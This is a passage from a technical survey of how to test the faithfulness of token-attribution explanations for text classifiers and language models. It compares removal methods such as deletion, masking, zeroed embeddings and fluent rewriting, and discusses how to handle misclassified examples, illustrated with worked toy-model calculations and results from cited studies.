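A tester can remove a token by deleting it, replacing it with a marker or other text, or blocking the rest of the model from using it. Each method gives the model a different input. The toy model gives 0.269 whether we delete "superb" or swap it for a neutral word, because its neutral words have zero weight. Real models often give different outputs for the two.

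Two experiments compare removal methods on the same texts. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, on SST-2 and on SNLI, the dataset that supplied e-SNLI's sentence pairs. (Fine-tuning is further training on one task.) They removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens by five methods and recorded how often the models still gave the right label. Every method removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy are mostly due to the method.

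Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested two versions of Gemma 2B, a small generative model. They fine-tuned one for the task and used the other, which was trained to follow instructions, without fine-tuning. They counted a damaged text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99 per cent of 200 original texts. The table gives the share of damaged SST-2 sentences that were out-of-distribution by this measure. The ranges cover the three attribution methods used to choose the tokens.

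| Removal method | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Blocked attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Fluent rewriting | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

The low figures for the fine-tuned model are hard to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh point out that fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model less sensitive to changes of style. The damaged sentences may really affect this model little, or its probabilities may no longer reflect the damage.

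### Deletion

Deleting tokens closes the gap they leave, so the model receives a shorter text with no sign that anything is missing. Words that were apart become adjacent, which can create a new meaning. If we delete "thin but the acting is" from the toy sentence, we get "The plot is superb", which is fluent but means something the original did not.

Deletion works on closed models because it needs no access to the model's internals, but it usually leaves sentence fragments. In Hase and colleagues' experiment, RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 was up to 4.72 points lower after deletion than after blocking attention to the same tokens.

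### Mask and padding tokens

A mask token fills the place of a missing token. The text keeps its length and order, so the model still receives information about how many tokens are missing and where they were.

Replacing tokens with a mask token suits BERT and similar models, which are trained to fill in masked words. But according to *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024), fine-tuning may erase what these models learned about the mask token, and they usually train with only 12 to 15 per cent of tokens masked. A deletion test may mask half the text or more.

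GPT-2 and most chat models were trained to predict the next token, without mask tokens. Testers sometimes use the unknown-word token instead, or the padding token, a filler that makes texts equally long. Basu and Chakraborty tried both on 100 SST-2 sentences with GPT-2. Attention's win rate was 59.8 per cent under deletion, 12.9 with unknown-word tokens and 13.4 with padding. The last two rates are far below chance, so the replacement tokens must have lowered them, either by favouring the random sets or by producing many ties. Basu and Chakraborty called the masked outputs degenerate and dropped masking for generative models.

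### Blocked attention and zeroed embeddings

A tester with access to the model's internals can leave the text unchanged and stop every other token from attending to the removed one, so the removed token's position stays in the sequence as a gap. In Hase and colleagues' comparison, blocked attention and mask tokens did the least damage to BERT and RoBERTa, and they recommend one of the two for models without special training. The advice doesn't carry over to chat models, since blocking attention put most of the sentences out of distribution for the instruction-tuned Gemma.

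Another internal method sets the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input, to zero. No real token has an all-zero embedding. BERT's accuracy on SST-2 was up to 10.45 points lower with zeroing than with mask tokens.

Zhao and Aletras zero only part of each embedding in their soft metrics. This resembles dropout, a training technique that zeroes random numbers inside a network, so a model trained with dropout may handle partly zeroed embeddings better. They also tried adding random noise and altering the attention weights, but both worked less well. But a token that keeps half its numbers may still be recognisable, and then the test has only weakened the evidence. The soft metrics' higher diagnosticity doesn't show directly that their damaged inputs are closer to the training data.

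Zeroing a token can also change the attention that other tokens receive. Huang and Chan therefore distinguish between letting the model recompute its attention weights from the altered input and holding the weights at their values for the intact text. Suppose an output is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, where 0.6 and 0.4 are the attention weights of two tokens and 1 and 0.5 are their contents. If we zero the first token's content and hold the weights fixed, the output falls to 0.2. If the model instead recomputes the weights and moves all its attention to the second token, the output falls only to 0.5. The first token therefore seems twice as influential when the weights are fixed.

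Removing a token while keeping the attention weights fixed measures how much the token's content contributed to the original computation. Recomputing the weights shows what the model does without the token, and only this method corresponds to deleting a word from a prompt.

### Words from other texts

Replacement fills the gaps with other words, which keeps the text at its original length. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) tests next-word explanations in two versions, one with an empty token in each gap and one with random words from the model's vocabulary. Basu and Chakraborty take the replacement words from other texts in the same dataset and exclude words they have listed as typical of a label.

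For the example "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", deletion leaves the model with "gorgeous seductive", and the explanation scores 0.72. With replacement, the model receives "gorgeous a seductive an" and the score is 0.61. Replacement also lowers the win rate from 92 to 68 per cent.

Replacing removed tokens with words from other reviews can add new evidence, because those words may be positive or negative. Basu and Chakraborty estimated that gaps in their list of such words would affect at most 0.2 per cent of texts. That estimate assumes four random draws from a vocabulary of 50,000, but keeping 20 per cent of an 18-token sentence means replacing 14 tokens. When they checked 490 filled-in texts, 3.7 per cent contained suspect words. The win rate differed by 3 points between those texts and the clean ones, which was not significant, but only about 18 texts were suspect. The list also had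 no topic words for AG News, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic.

Testers can also let a language model propose words for the gaps and average the results over its proposals. Hase and colleagues tested this with BERT's proposals, and accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best method. Some of that loss may come from changes to the right label rather than from damaged text. If BERT fills the gap in "the acting is" with "terrible", the right label changes, and a good classifier should lose accuracy against the original label.

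### Fluent rewriting

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's method replaces the chosen tokens with text that reads naturally and supports a different label. They fine-tune a second model, the editor, to restore the original sentence from its label and a copy with 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens masked.

In the test, the tester masks the 10 per cent of tokens that the attribution method ranks highest. The editor receives the masked sentence and the label that the tested model ranked second, and fills the gaps to fit that label. If the tested model's prediction doesn't flip, the tester masks another 10 per cent, up to 50 per cent. The score is the average share of tokens masked, and lower is better.

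With the fine-tuned Gemma on SST-2 and the smallest editor, the best gradient methods had to change about 33 per cent of the tokens to flip the prediction, compared with 44.6 per cent when tokens were chosen at random. With the instruction-tuned Gemma, the best method, occlusion, needed 40.8 per cent, compared with 44.8 per cent for random choice. On AG News, no method consistently beat random choice for the instruction-tuned model. Texts whose prediction never flips are counted as 50 per cent, which makes the differences between methods look smaller than they would without that limit.

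Rewriting keeps the text close to natural language, but it measures something different from deletion because the editor removes evidence for one label and also adds evidence for another. If the model's answer flips, that shows that changing these words can change the answer, but it doesn't show what the model would have answered without them. The method also needs a trained editor and is slow on long texts. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the editor may learn shortcuts that happen to flip the tested model's answer.

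### Damaged text or lost evidence

The usual objection to removal tests, which comes from work on image models, is that the tester cannot tell whether the model's output changed because evidence was removed or because the removal damaged the input.

Hase and colleagues think this argument is too weak. If a tester replaces some tokens and a trained model's prediction changes, the replacement clearly caused the change. Training on such inputs might have led to a different answer, but it would also have produced a different model.

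Hase and colleagues argue that people expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike any in training, the model's output also depends on its starting weights and the settings its designers chose. The researchers call scores from such inputs "socially misaligned" because they convey something other than what people expect.

They give an example in which BERT learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word always leaves a lone mask, an input that never occurred in training. Suppose the model gives "superb" a 0.9 probability of being positive. If it happens to give the lone mask 0.2, the word's importance, measured as the drop in probability, is 0.7. If a model from another training run gives the mask 0.7, the importance is 0.2, even if both models learned the same thing about "superb".

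I find this the better argument because it identifies the harm even when the test is perfectly repeatable. It also explains why a large fall can be real but misleading.

### Damage that differs between tokens

A random baseline with the same removal method corrects only for the average damage, so it fails when deleting some words does more damage than deleting others. Amara and colleagues treat words high in the grammatical tree, usually the verb and the subject, as the sentence's foundations. Deleting a verb may break a sentence when deleting an article would not.

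Suppose that deleting either "is" from the toy sentence lowers a real model's output by 0.10, and deleting any other word lowers it by 0.02, purely because the sentence is broken. The average fall over the nine words is 0.038. If an explanation marks the first "is", deleting that word produces a fall 2.6 times the average and larger than the fall for seven of the nine words, although "is" carries no sentiment.

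The choice of tokens to delete can apparently greatly affect how many of the shortened texts are out-of-distribution. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh deleted the same shares of tokens from the same sentences, varying only which tokens they deleted. For the instruction-tuned Gemma, 19.9 per cent of the shortened texts were out-of-distribution when a gradient method chose the tokens, and 81.4 per cent when KernelSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP, chose them. Yet in the rewriting test on SST-2, KernelSHAP was barely better than random choice at finding the tokens that mattered to the label.

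Matching the random tokens on word class reduces this problem. A tester can also record the probability the model assigns to each shortened text. If deleting the explanation's tokens leaves much less probable text than deleting random ones, some of the explanation's advantage may come from damage to the text.

### Two methods applied to the same explanations

Basu and Chakraborty ran their ICE test with deletion and with replacement on 28 combinations of model and dataset, using attention scores. Each method had its own random sets. At their 55 per cent cut-off, the verdict differed between the two methods for five of the 28 combinations. The table shows those five and one where the methods agree.

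| Model and dataset | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2, AG News | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1, IMDb | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The Llama 3.2 result is the most striking. A tester who used only deletion would put attention slightly ahead of gradients, while one who used only replacement would put it 41 points behind. The win rate for gradient scores hardly changed (83.7 per cent under deletion, 83.4 under replacement), so replacement did not simply make the test useless for that model and dataset.

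Most gaps were much smaller. On the three datasets of short texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in two thirds of the settings, but the median gap was only 1.7 points. On IMDb's long reviews, replacement gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models, and raised Llama 3.2's from 71.3 to 91.8 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly degraded text, whereas replacement preserves its length.

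The choice of removal method matters more in ICE than in many other tests because ICE keeps only the top 20 per cent of tokens. It removes about 14 tokens from an 18-token sentence, whereas a comprehensiveness test at 20 per cent removes about four. From an IMDb review cut to 512 tokens, ICE keeps only about 100, so the model reads either 100 scattered tokens on their own or the same 100 among some 400 unrelated words, depending on the method. The 44-point gap for Llama 3.2 shows how far the results of two methods can differ under heavy removal, but it is not an estimate of the gap when a tester deletes three highlighted words.

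Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both methods and treating a disagreement as real uncertainty. They also checked both methods on clear cases. Both gave a win rate of zero in four examples where gradients had picked a function word, and both gave high win rates in two settings that Basu and Chakraborty considered clearly faithful. This is only somewhat reassuring, because any two methods should agree on easy cases. Agreement is also weaker evidence if both methods damage the text in the same way.

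With DeepSeek, replacement produced no valid output in Hindi or Chinese, which Basu and Chakraborty attribute to a tokenizer failure.

### Training the model on damaged text

Another remedy is to train the model on inputs with missing tokens. For each explanation method, early versions removed the tokens it marked from the training data and retrained the model. This takes a lot of compute. The pattern of gaps can also reveal the label, because the explanation selects tokens based on a label, and the retrained model may simply learn to predict the label from that pattern.

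Removing tokens at random avoids this leak. Hase and colleagues add a copy of every training text with the same label and a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its tokens kept. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but accuracy on texts with tokens removed rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

The training also changed the scores of explanations. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 points. On SNLI, Anchors, which looks for a few words that almost always determine the prediction, had a better sufficiency score than LIME on the ordinary model (11.9 against 20.0, where lower is better) but a worse one on the specially trained model (31.0 against 27.1). Hase and colleagues conclude that the high scores on ordinary models partly reflect how easily broken text pushes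 these models' confidence to an extreme.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar use a wider range of masking rates. They leave half of each training batch intact and give each text in the other half its own masking rate, drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 100 per cent. In tests with RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets, they found no loss of accuracy on intact texts. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and some runs on two synthetic datasets did not converge.

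They checked the result in two ways:

- With every token masked, only the length of the text remains, so a sensible model should do at least as well as always guessing the commonest label. Ordinary fine-tuning fell below that level and masked fine-tuning reached it.
- A statistical test compared the model's internal numbers on masked test texts with those on masked validation texts. It consistently found no sign of a mismatch after masked fine-tuning, apart from a few datasets at full masking. Such a test can detect a mismatch but cannot prove that there is none.

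Madsen and colleagues then masked tokens in order of importance, recalculating the scores after each step, and measured the gap between the resulting accuracy and accuracy under random masking. On SST-2 the average gap was 51.6 points for occlusion with signed scores, 31.8 for signed integrated gradients and 12.2 for plain gradients. Signed input-times-gradient scored −3.7, worse than random. Occlusion again benefits from the test because it also computes its scores by masking tokens.

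The method depends on models that already have a mask token. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding masks to generative models through extra training, or explaining in the prompt that some words are redacted, but leave both for future work.

### F-Fidelity and its result on text

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original model and fine-tunes a copy on inputs with random parts removed. The test then removes at most a share β of the input, the same limit used in training.

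Suppose a text has 100 tokens, β = 0.1, and the explanation marks 40 tokens. If the tester plans to remove a random half of the marked tokens, the limit reduces the 20 removals to 10. The tester repeats the random draw several times and averages the change in the copy's accuracy. The same limit applies to removing unmarked tokens.

To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from an established method and replaced growing shares of them with noise, so the correct ranking was known. On images, plain removal often ranked the explanations incorrectly. In one test on a standard image dataset, where a perfect correlation with the correct ranking would have been −1, plain removal scored 0.81 and F-Fidelity scored −0.60.

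F-Fidelity lost its advantage on text. Plain removal recovered the ranking almost perfectly at nearly every explanation size in tests on SST-2 and BoolQ with an LSTM, an older type of network. Zheng and colleagues recommend the simpler metrics for many language tasks.

That result does not show that deletion is a sound test in general. The networks were trained for their tasks, as was the fine-tuned Gemma that seemed unaffected by damaged text, whereas the instruction-tuned Gemma behaved very differently. Ranking explanations by how much noise they contain is also easier than ranking two good methods that highlight different words.

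### The adapted model or the deployed one

Basu and Chakraborty object that F-Fidelity tests an adapted copy of the model instead of the deployed one. An auditor wants to know whether explanations of the deployed model are faithful, and a good score for the copy may not transfer. Basu and Chakraborty also note that adapting a model takes hours for each dataset, while ICE takes minutes. Hase and colleagues' results support the concern about transfer, since training on damaged texts changed both the scores and the ranking of explanation methods.

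The argument for adaptation is that testing the deployed model also has a flaw. If the model's response to a broken sentence depends on accidents of training, then even a precise measurement of that response is weak evidence of how the model uses words in normal text. Replacement, ICE's alternative, has the same problem, because a sentence filled with unrelated words is also unlike the training data.

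Madsen and colleagues agree with Basu and Chakraborty that the tested model and the deployed model should be the same. They largely avoid the conflict by training the model for the test before release and deploying that adapted model. Hase and colleagues do the same. However, only the developer can do this, and the published evidence covers classifiers rather than large chat models.

For everyone else, the deployed model is the right one to test, as long as the claim names the removal method, because "necessary under deletion" is a narrower claim than "necessary". Zheng and colleagues suggest first running a check that takes little compute, removing random tokens at several rates to see how fast accuracy drops. If accuracy holds up well at the rate the explanation test will use, plain deletion is probably adequate. If accuracy collapses, the tester should remove fewer tokens, or run a second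 method that damages the text differently and give each method its own random baseline.

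## Testing explanations of misclassified examples

Suppose the toy sentence, labeled positive so far, instead comes from a two-star review and the dataset labels it negative. The model still gives positive a probability of 0.731, so its prediction is now wrong. The weights haven't changed, and "superb" is still the reason for the prediction. A deletion test should therefore give the same result as before, but whether it does depends on which number the tester follows.

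### Why the target is the predicted label

The table shows four numbers a tester might follow when deleting "superb".

| Number followed | Full sentence | Without "superb" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of positive (the predicted label) | 0.731 | 0.269 | falls by 0.462 |
| Probability of negative (the reference label) | 0.269 | 0.731 | rises by 0.462 |
| Probability of whichever label is on top | 0.731 | 0.731 | none |
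| Accuracy on this text | 0 | 1 | rises by 1 |

The target has to be the label the model predicted for the full text, and it has to stay the same after the deletion. If the tester uses the reference label instead, "superb" gets a comprehensiveness of −0.462, the lowest of any word in the sentence, and "thin" gets the highest, 0.150, although it worked against the prediction. If the tester uses the probability of whichever label is on top, deleting "superb" produces no change, even though it reverses the model's prediction.

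If there are only two labels, measuring the probability of the reference label instead of the predicted one reverses the sign of the change, which a careful tester could correct. With more labels, the measurement can miss the change entirely. Suppose AG News labels a headline about chip tariffs as Business, but a model gives Sci/Tech 0.50, Business 0.30, World 0.15 and Sports 0.05. Deleting the word "chip" lowers Sci/Tech to 0.20 and raises World to 0.45, leaving the other two unchanged. The prediction changes from Sci/Tech to World, but neither the probability of Business nor the model's accuracy reflects this, because Business stays at 0.30 and both predictions are wrong.

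The attribution scores must also be for the predicted label, since attribution methods score tokens for one class at a time. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, used the scores for the reference label when they compared explanations with human markings, which makes sense because people mark the words that support that label. In a deletion test of a misclassified example, those scores would be misleading. The occlusion scores for "negative" put "thin" first, and deleting "thin" makes the model more confident in "positive", so the method would seem to fail only because the scores were for the wrong label.

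For generated text, the equivalent of the predicted label is the text the model produced. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, record a model's response, right or wrong, and measure how likely it remains as they remove parts of the input. The test in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets the embeddings of selected tokens to zero and instead tracks the probability of the correct next token. The two targets are the same when the model produces the correct token. When it doesn't, the second test measures support for an answer the model didn't give.

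Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, explain the difference between the logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) of the wrong token and a correct alternative. Explaining this difference addresses why the model preferred one answer to the other, which is often what someone fixing an error wants to know. In the tariff example, deleting "chip" changes the logit difference between Sci/Tech and Business from 0.51 to −0.41, so this target does register the change. The difference would also change if a deletion only made the correct answer more likely, so testers should also report the fall in the predicted label's probability.

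### Why accuracy is a poor outcome measure

Deleting tokens can only lower accuracy on texts the model classified correctly and only raise it on texts it misclassified, so the change in overall accuracy is the difference between the two effects. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 texts correctly. If deletion makes 10 per cent of the correct predictions wrong and 40 per cent of the wrong ones correct, 80 predictions change in each direction and accuracy stays at 80 per cent, although 160 predictions have changed.

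Suppose a task has two labels and deletion flips the same share f of correct and incorrect predictions. If the original accuracy is a, it falls by f(2a − 1). When f is 20 per cent, accuracy falls by 18 points for a model that starts at 95 per cent and by 4 points for one that starts at 60 per cent, even though their explanations could be equally good.

Atanasova and colleagues' measure of faithfulness has this problem. They mask 10 per cent of the tokens, then 20 per cent and so on, in order of attribution score, and record the fall in F1, which measures agreement with the reference labels. On film reviews, their BERT model started from an F1 of 0.856 and their LSTM from 0.567. If we treat F1 as accuracy, flipping a fifth of the predictions would lower BERT's F1 by roughly 14 points and the LSTM's by 3. It is still reasonable to compare attribution methods on one model, but not to compare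 their faithfulness scores across the two models.

In the worst case, accuracy is already so low that deleting words can barely reduce it. With one of the prompts Basu and Chakraborty tried, GPT-2 labelled only 2 per cent of IMDb reviews correctly, so accuracy could fall by at most two points, however important the deleted words were. Their own test tracks the predicted label, so it still produced usable win rates (34.8 per cent for attention and 33.2 per cent for gradients).

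### The AG News ablation

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, gives enough detail to show the cancellation in a real model. Patil had DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, label 7,458 AG News stories. The model then labelled them again after the removal of words that supported a label, words that contradicted it, or a random set of words. The last two columns count the stories that changed between right and wrong relative to random removal.

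| Words removed | Accuracy | Right under random removal, now wrong | Wrong under random removal, now right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | – | – |
| Random | 85.37% | – | – |
| Supporting | 84.75% | 276 | 230 |
| Contradicting | 87.68% | 98 | 270 |

Removing the supporting words instead of random ones lowered accuracy by 0.62 points, or 46 stories. This was the net effect of 276 predictions going from right to wrong and 230 going from wrong to right, 506 in total. Patil also reports that about 7.3 per cent of all predictions, or roughly 544, differed between the two conditions, so the net drop is less than a tenth of the number that changed. The remaining 40 or so must have moved from one wrong label to another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

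The wrong predictions were also easier to change. Under random removal, the model got about 6,367 stories right and 1,091 wrong. Removing the supporting words instead made 4 per cent of the right predictions wrong and 21 per cent of the wrong predictions right.

A weakness of these counts is that both compared versions of each story have words removed. If the model was right on the full story and the random removal made it wrong, then removing the supporting words "fixes" an error that the test itself created. A cleaner design would sort the stories by whether the model was right on the full text. It would also compare two different random removals to see how many predictions change by chance.

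The ablation doesn't test DeepSeek's explanations either, because the words came from a separate linear model that Patil trained on AG News. A word counted as supporting if it supported the label that the linear model predicted, so when the two models disagreed, the "supporting" words supported a label that DeepSeek hadn't chosen.

This probably explains the most surprising result in the table, the three-point rise in DeepSeek's accuracy from 84.7 per cent. In a simple additive model, deleting words that contradict the model's own prediction can never flip it. Deleting "thin" from the toy sentence only makes the model more confident in "positive", so if the reference label is negative the model stays wrong. If the contradicting words had been chosen using DeepSeek's own prediction, and DeepSeek behaved roughly additively, its accuracy would not have changed. A likely reason for the rise is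 that removing words that contradict the linear model's answer edits each story in favour of that answer, which gives DeepSeek a hint from a classifier trained on the reference labels.

The ablation supports Patil's claim that the linear model's words affect DeepSeek's predictions, but it provides little evidence about whether an explanation of a particular prediction is faithful.

### Why errors are worth testing

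An explanation can pass a deletion test on correct predictions without depending on the model at all. Suppose the toy model has also learned a weight of +2 for "acting", perhaps because the positive reviews in its training data often discussed the cast. It then gives "The acting is superb" a 0.982 probability of being positive. A published list of sentiment words would mark "superb". Deleting that word lowers the probability by 0.101, as much as deleting "acting" does, so the list gets the highest possible score.

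A reader would call "The acting is thin" negative, but the model assigns the positive label a probability of 0.731. The list marks "thin", the only sentiment word. Deleting it raises that probability by 0.150, while deleting "acting" lowers it by 0.462. Because the word a person would highlight is not the word that drove the prediction, the test can tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one.

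Errors are also what people most want explained, because they want to fix them. In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) describe an image classifier that mistook a jay for a little blue heron. Two existing methods explained this with "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which would fit almost any bird. The paper's method, FaithTrace, gave "wetland habitat". Most of the heron pictures in the training data show wetlands, so the classifier had probably learned to use the background.

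A model's explanation of its own error can also be misleading. In an example from *NeuroFaith* (2025), a language model had to combine two facts and gave the wrong answer, "Jobete Music". Its explanation named Sam Cooke as the link between the facts. But when the researchers decoded the model's internal states, they found the correct link, Louis Armstrong, and not Sam Cooke. The explanation didn't match the computation in this case, though this is a single example.

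Tan and colleagues collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and coding. For each failure, they looked for the earliest token at which the output went wrong, and then for a replacement token that put the model back on a correct path. On average, masking about two of the input tokens that their attribution method ranked highest was enough to turn the model away from the wrong token. This suggests a practical way to find the part of a prompt that causes an error.

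Only about a fifth of the failures yielded a usable pair of tokens, from 17 per cent on the agent tasks to 41 per cent in mathematics. Tan and colleagues also required a logit difference above 1, which means the wrong token had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the right one. They did so partly because changing the precision of the model's arithmetic can shift the difference by about 0.5. Their findings therefore apply to errors where the model clearly preferred the wrong token and a single token made the difference between success and failure.

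Their most common type of failure is one that a deletion test handles badly. In one case, the user had forbidden commas and the smallest model wrote one anyway. Its attribution scores gave almost no weight to the word "commas" in the instruction, whereas a larger model's scores gave the word a clear weight against the comma. The small model erred because it ignored this word, and deleting an ignored word changes little, so a faithful explanation of the error would leave out the word that a person would point to. A deletion test can show which words the model used, but the tester needs something else, such as a better model, to find the words it should have used.

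Some errors don't come from any input word. Many of the mathematics failures remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced the influence through the model's layers. In one, the model had to continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175 to the power of 20 and chose the wrong digit. The fault is probably in the calculation, so no choice of prompt tokens would explain it well.

### Why errors need a group of their own

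There are also good reasons to leave errors out of the main average, or at least to report them separately.

Some "errors" are correct predictions with a wrong reference label. DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.5 per cent on the 25,000 IMDb reviews in Patil's study, which leaves 875 errors. If 1 per cent of the reference labels were wrong and the model got nearly all of those reviews right, about 250 of the 875 errors would be mistakes in the dataset. This share grows as the model becomes more accurate. The deletion test still works on these texts because it follows the predicted label, but they are wrongly grouped with the misclassified examples, so somebody should read the errors before drawing conclusions from them.

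There may also be very few errors. At 96.5 per cent accuracy, a test on 500 texts would include about 18, too few for a narrow confidence interval, and finding 100 would take nearly 2,900 texts. But pooling errors with correct predictions hides how well the errors are explained. If the average comprehensiveness were 0.30 on correct predictions and zero on errors, the pooled average would be 0.29, even though the explanations of errors were useless.

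A tester can deliberately collect more errors, as Yamauchi and colleagues did with 100 misclassified images per classifier. Correctly classified and misclassified examples then need separate averages, because a pooled average would no longer describe the model's normal use.

### Confidence as a confounder

Models are often less confident when they are wrong, and low confidence limits how far the predicted probability can fall when the marked words are deleted, however good the explanation is. If the deletion removes all the evidence, a model with two labels should end up near 0.5, which is a fall of 0.45 from a starting probability of 0.95 but only 0.05 from 0.55.

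When the tester deletes only one or two words, the bias can reverse. The table shows the toy model at four levels of confidence. In each row, the tester deletes either a word with a weight of 2 or a minor word with a weight of 0.5.

| Score z | Probability of predicted label | Fall, word of weight 2 | Fall, word of weight 0.5 | Deletions that flip the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.408 | 0.124 | both |
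| 1 | 0.731 | 0.462 | 0.109 | weight 2 only |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.222 | 0.028 | neither |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.016 | 0.002 | neither |

The important word has the same weight in every row, yet the fall in probability ranges from 0.462 to 0.016 because the logistic function is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. At the lowest confidence, deleting even the minor word flips the label. If a model's errors mostly have a z near 1 and its correct predictions a z near 3, the same explanation method would score about twice as high on errors. A tester might then wrongly conclude that the method explains errors better.

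A model can be unsure because the text has no strong evidence for any class or because it has strong evidence on both sides. Atanasova and colleagues assume the first, so they expect no token to get a high score. If "thin" had a weight of −1.8, the toy sentence would have a z of 0.2 and a probability of 0.550, and deleting "superb" would lower that probability by 0.408. A sentence with only a few faintly positive words could have the same probability, but deleting all of them would lower it by just 0.050. A tester who looks only at confidence can't distinguish these two kinds of text.

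Models can also be confident when they are wrong. In Basu and Chakraborty's experiment, GPT-2 had an average confidence of 88.9 per cent with one prompt for e-SNLI, but its accuracy was 31 per cent, about what guessing among three labels would give. With that prompt, attention had a win rate of 95.5 per cent and gradients had one of 24.0 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that confidence doesn't predict faithfulness, but they compared average confidence across prompts, so confidence could still be linked to faithfulness across texts within one prompt.

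The simplest control is to run the same test on each error and on a correct prediction with about the same starting probability, then compare the results. Measuring the fall in log-odds (z in the toy model) also helps, because deleting the important word lowers z by 2 in every row of the table. Real models aren't additive, so this correction is only approximate. Win rates are less sensitive to differences in starting probability, since they only compare sets of words from the same text.

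### Normalised scores near the empty-text score

Low confidence causes a different problem for normalised scores. ICE's NSR divides by the difference between the full text's score and the empty text's score, which can be tiny. Suppose the empty text scores 0.50. If the full text scores 0.95, keeping words that score 0.56 gives an NSR of 0.13, and keeping words that score 0.46 gives −0.09. If the full text scores 0.52, these NSRs become 3 and −2.

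A single text like this can dominate an average. Nine texts with an NSR of 0.8 and one with −10 have a mean of −0.28, which would make the explanations look harmful. Basu and Chakraborty mainly report win rates, partly because these stay stable when the denominator is small. A tester who wants an average NSR should use the median, or set a minimum denominator in advance and report how many texts it excludes from each group, since the excluded texts are likely to include a large share of the errors.

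When the denominator is small, the error can also come from the model's default prediction. If a model gives positive a probability of 0.70 for an empty text and 0.72 for the full one, it predicts positive even without the text. The text adds only 0.02, so no set of words can explain much of the prediction. Testers can find these cases by recording the predicted label for the empty text and counting how many errors have the same label.

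### Results split by correctness

Two recent studies tested explanations of right and wrong predictions separately. Neither is about text-only models.

Yuan and colleagues work with models that answer questions about images. In up to 20 steps, they blur parts of the image and replace words of the question with padding tokens, in order of attribution score. They track the likelihood of the model's original response and compute the area under the resulting curve. A lower area is better because it means the likelihood fell sooner. The table gives averages over three benchmarks for their method, VTRACE, and for the best of seven other methods.

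| What was removed | Answers | VTRACE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image parts only | correct | 0.333 | 0.377 |
| Image parts only | incorrect | 0.398 | 0.424 |
| Image parts and question words | correct | 0.171 | 0.209 |
| Image parts and question words | incorrect | 0.176 | 0.200 |

VTRACE did best on both correct and incorrect answers, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that its advantage doesn't depend on whether the answer was right. When they removed only image parts, all eight methods did worse on incorrect answers than on correct ones on each of the three benchmarks. When they removed question words as well, the methods did better on incorrect answers in 21 of the 24 comparisons, usually by a small margin.

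Attribution methods may look worse at explaining errors in the image results because the models relied on the image less, or more diffusely, when they got the answer wrong. Even a perfect ranking would then produce a slower fall. Each curve is also rescaled to run between the scores of the full and the fully altered input, so responses that barely depended on the image have noisier curves but count as much as those that depended on it heavily. The tables compare the eight methods with one another but not with a random ranking, which would show how much of the gap between the groups has nothing to do with the explanations.

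Yamauchi and colleagues test explanations that are short phrases, and they include a random baseline, which turns out to matter. Instead of deleting part of the image, they shift the classifier's internal representation of it away from the direction associated with a phrase and measure how much confidence in the predicted class falls. They run this test on a general sample of 1,000 images and on the 100 misclassified images per classifier. The baseline uses phrases drawn at random from the same list of candidates for the predicted class.

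| Classifier | Random phrases, general sample | Random phrases, errors | FaithTrace ÷ random, general sample | FaithTrace ÷ random, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.458 | 1.575 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.090 | 0.434 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 1.043 | 3.283 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| ViT | 0.033 | 0.293 | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 1.317 | 2.633 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

FaithTrace beat random phrases and the two older methods on the errors of all five classifiers. Relative to random phrases, though, its advantage was smaller on errors than on the general sample for every classifier. Its raw scores were about two to four times as high on errors, but the effect of random phrases was two to nine times as high, so the higher raw scores don't show that FaithTrace explains errors especially well.

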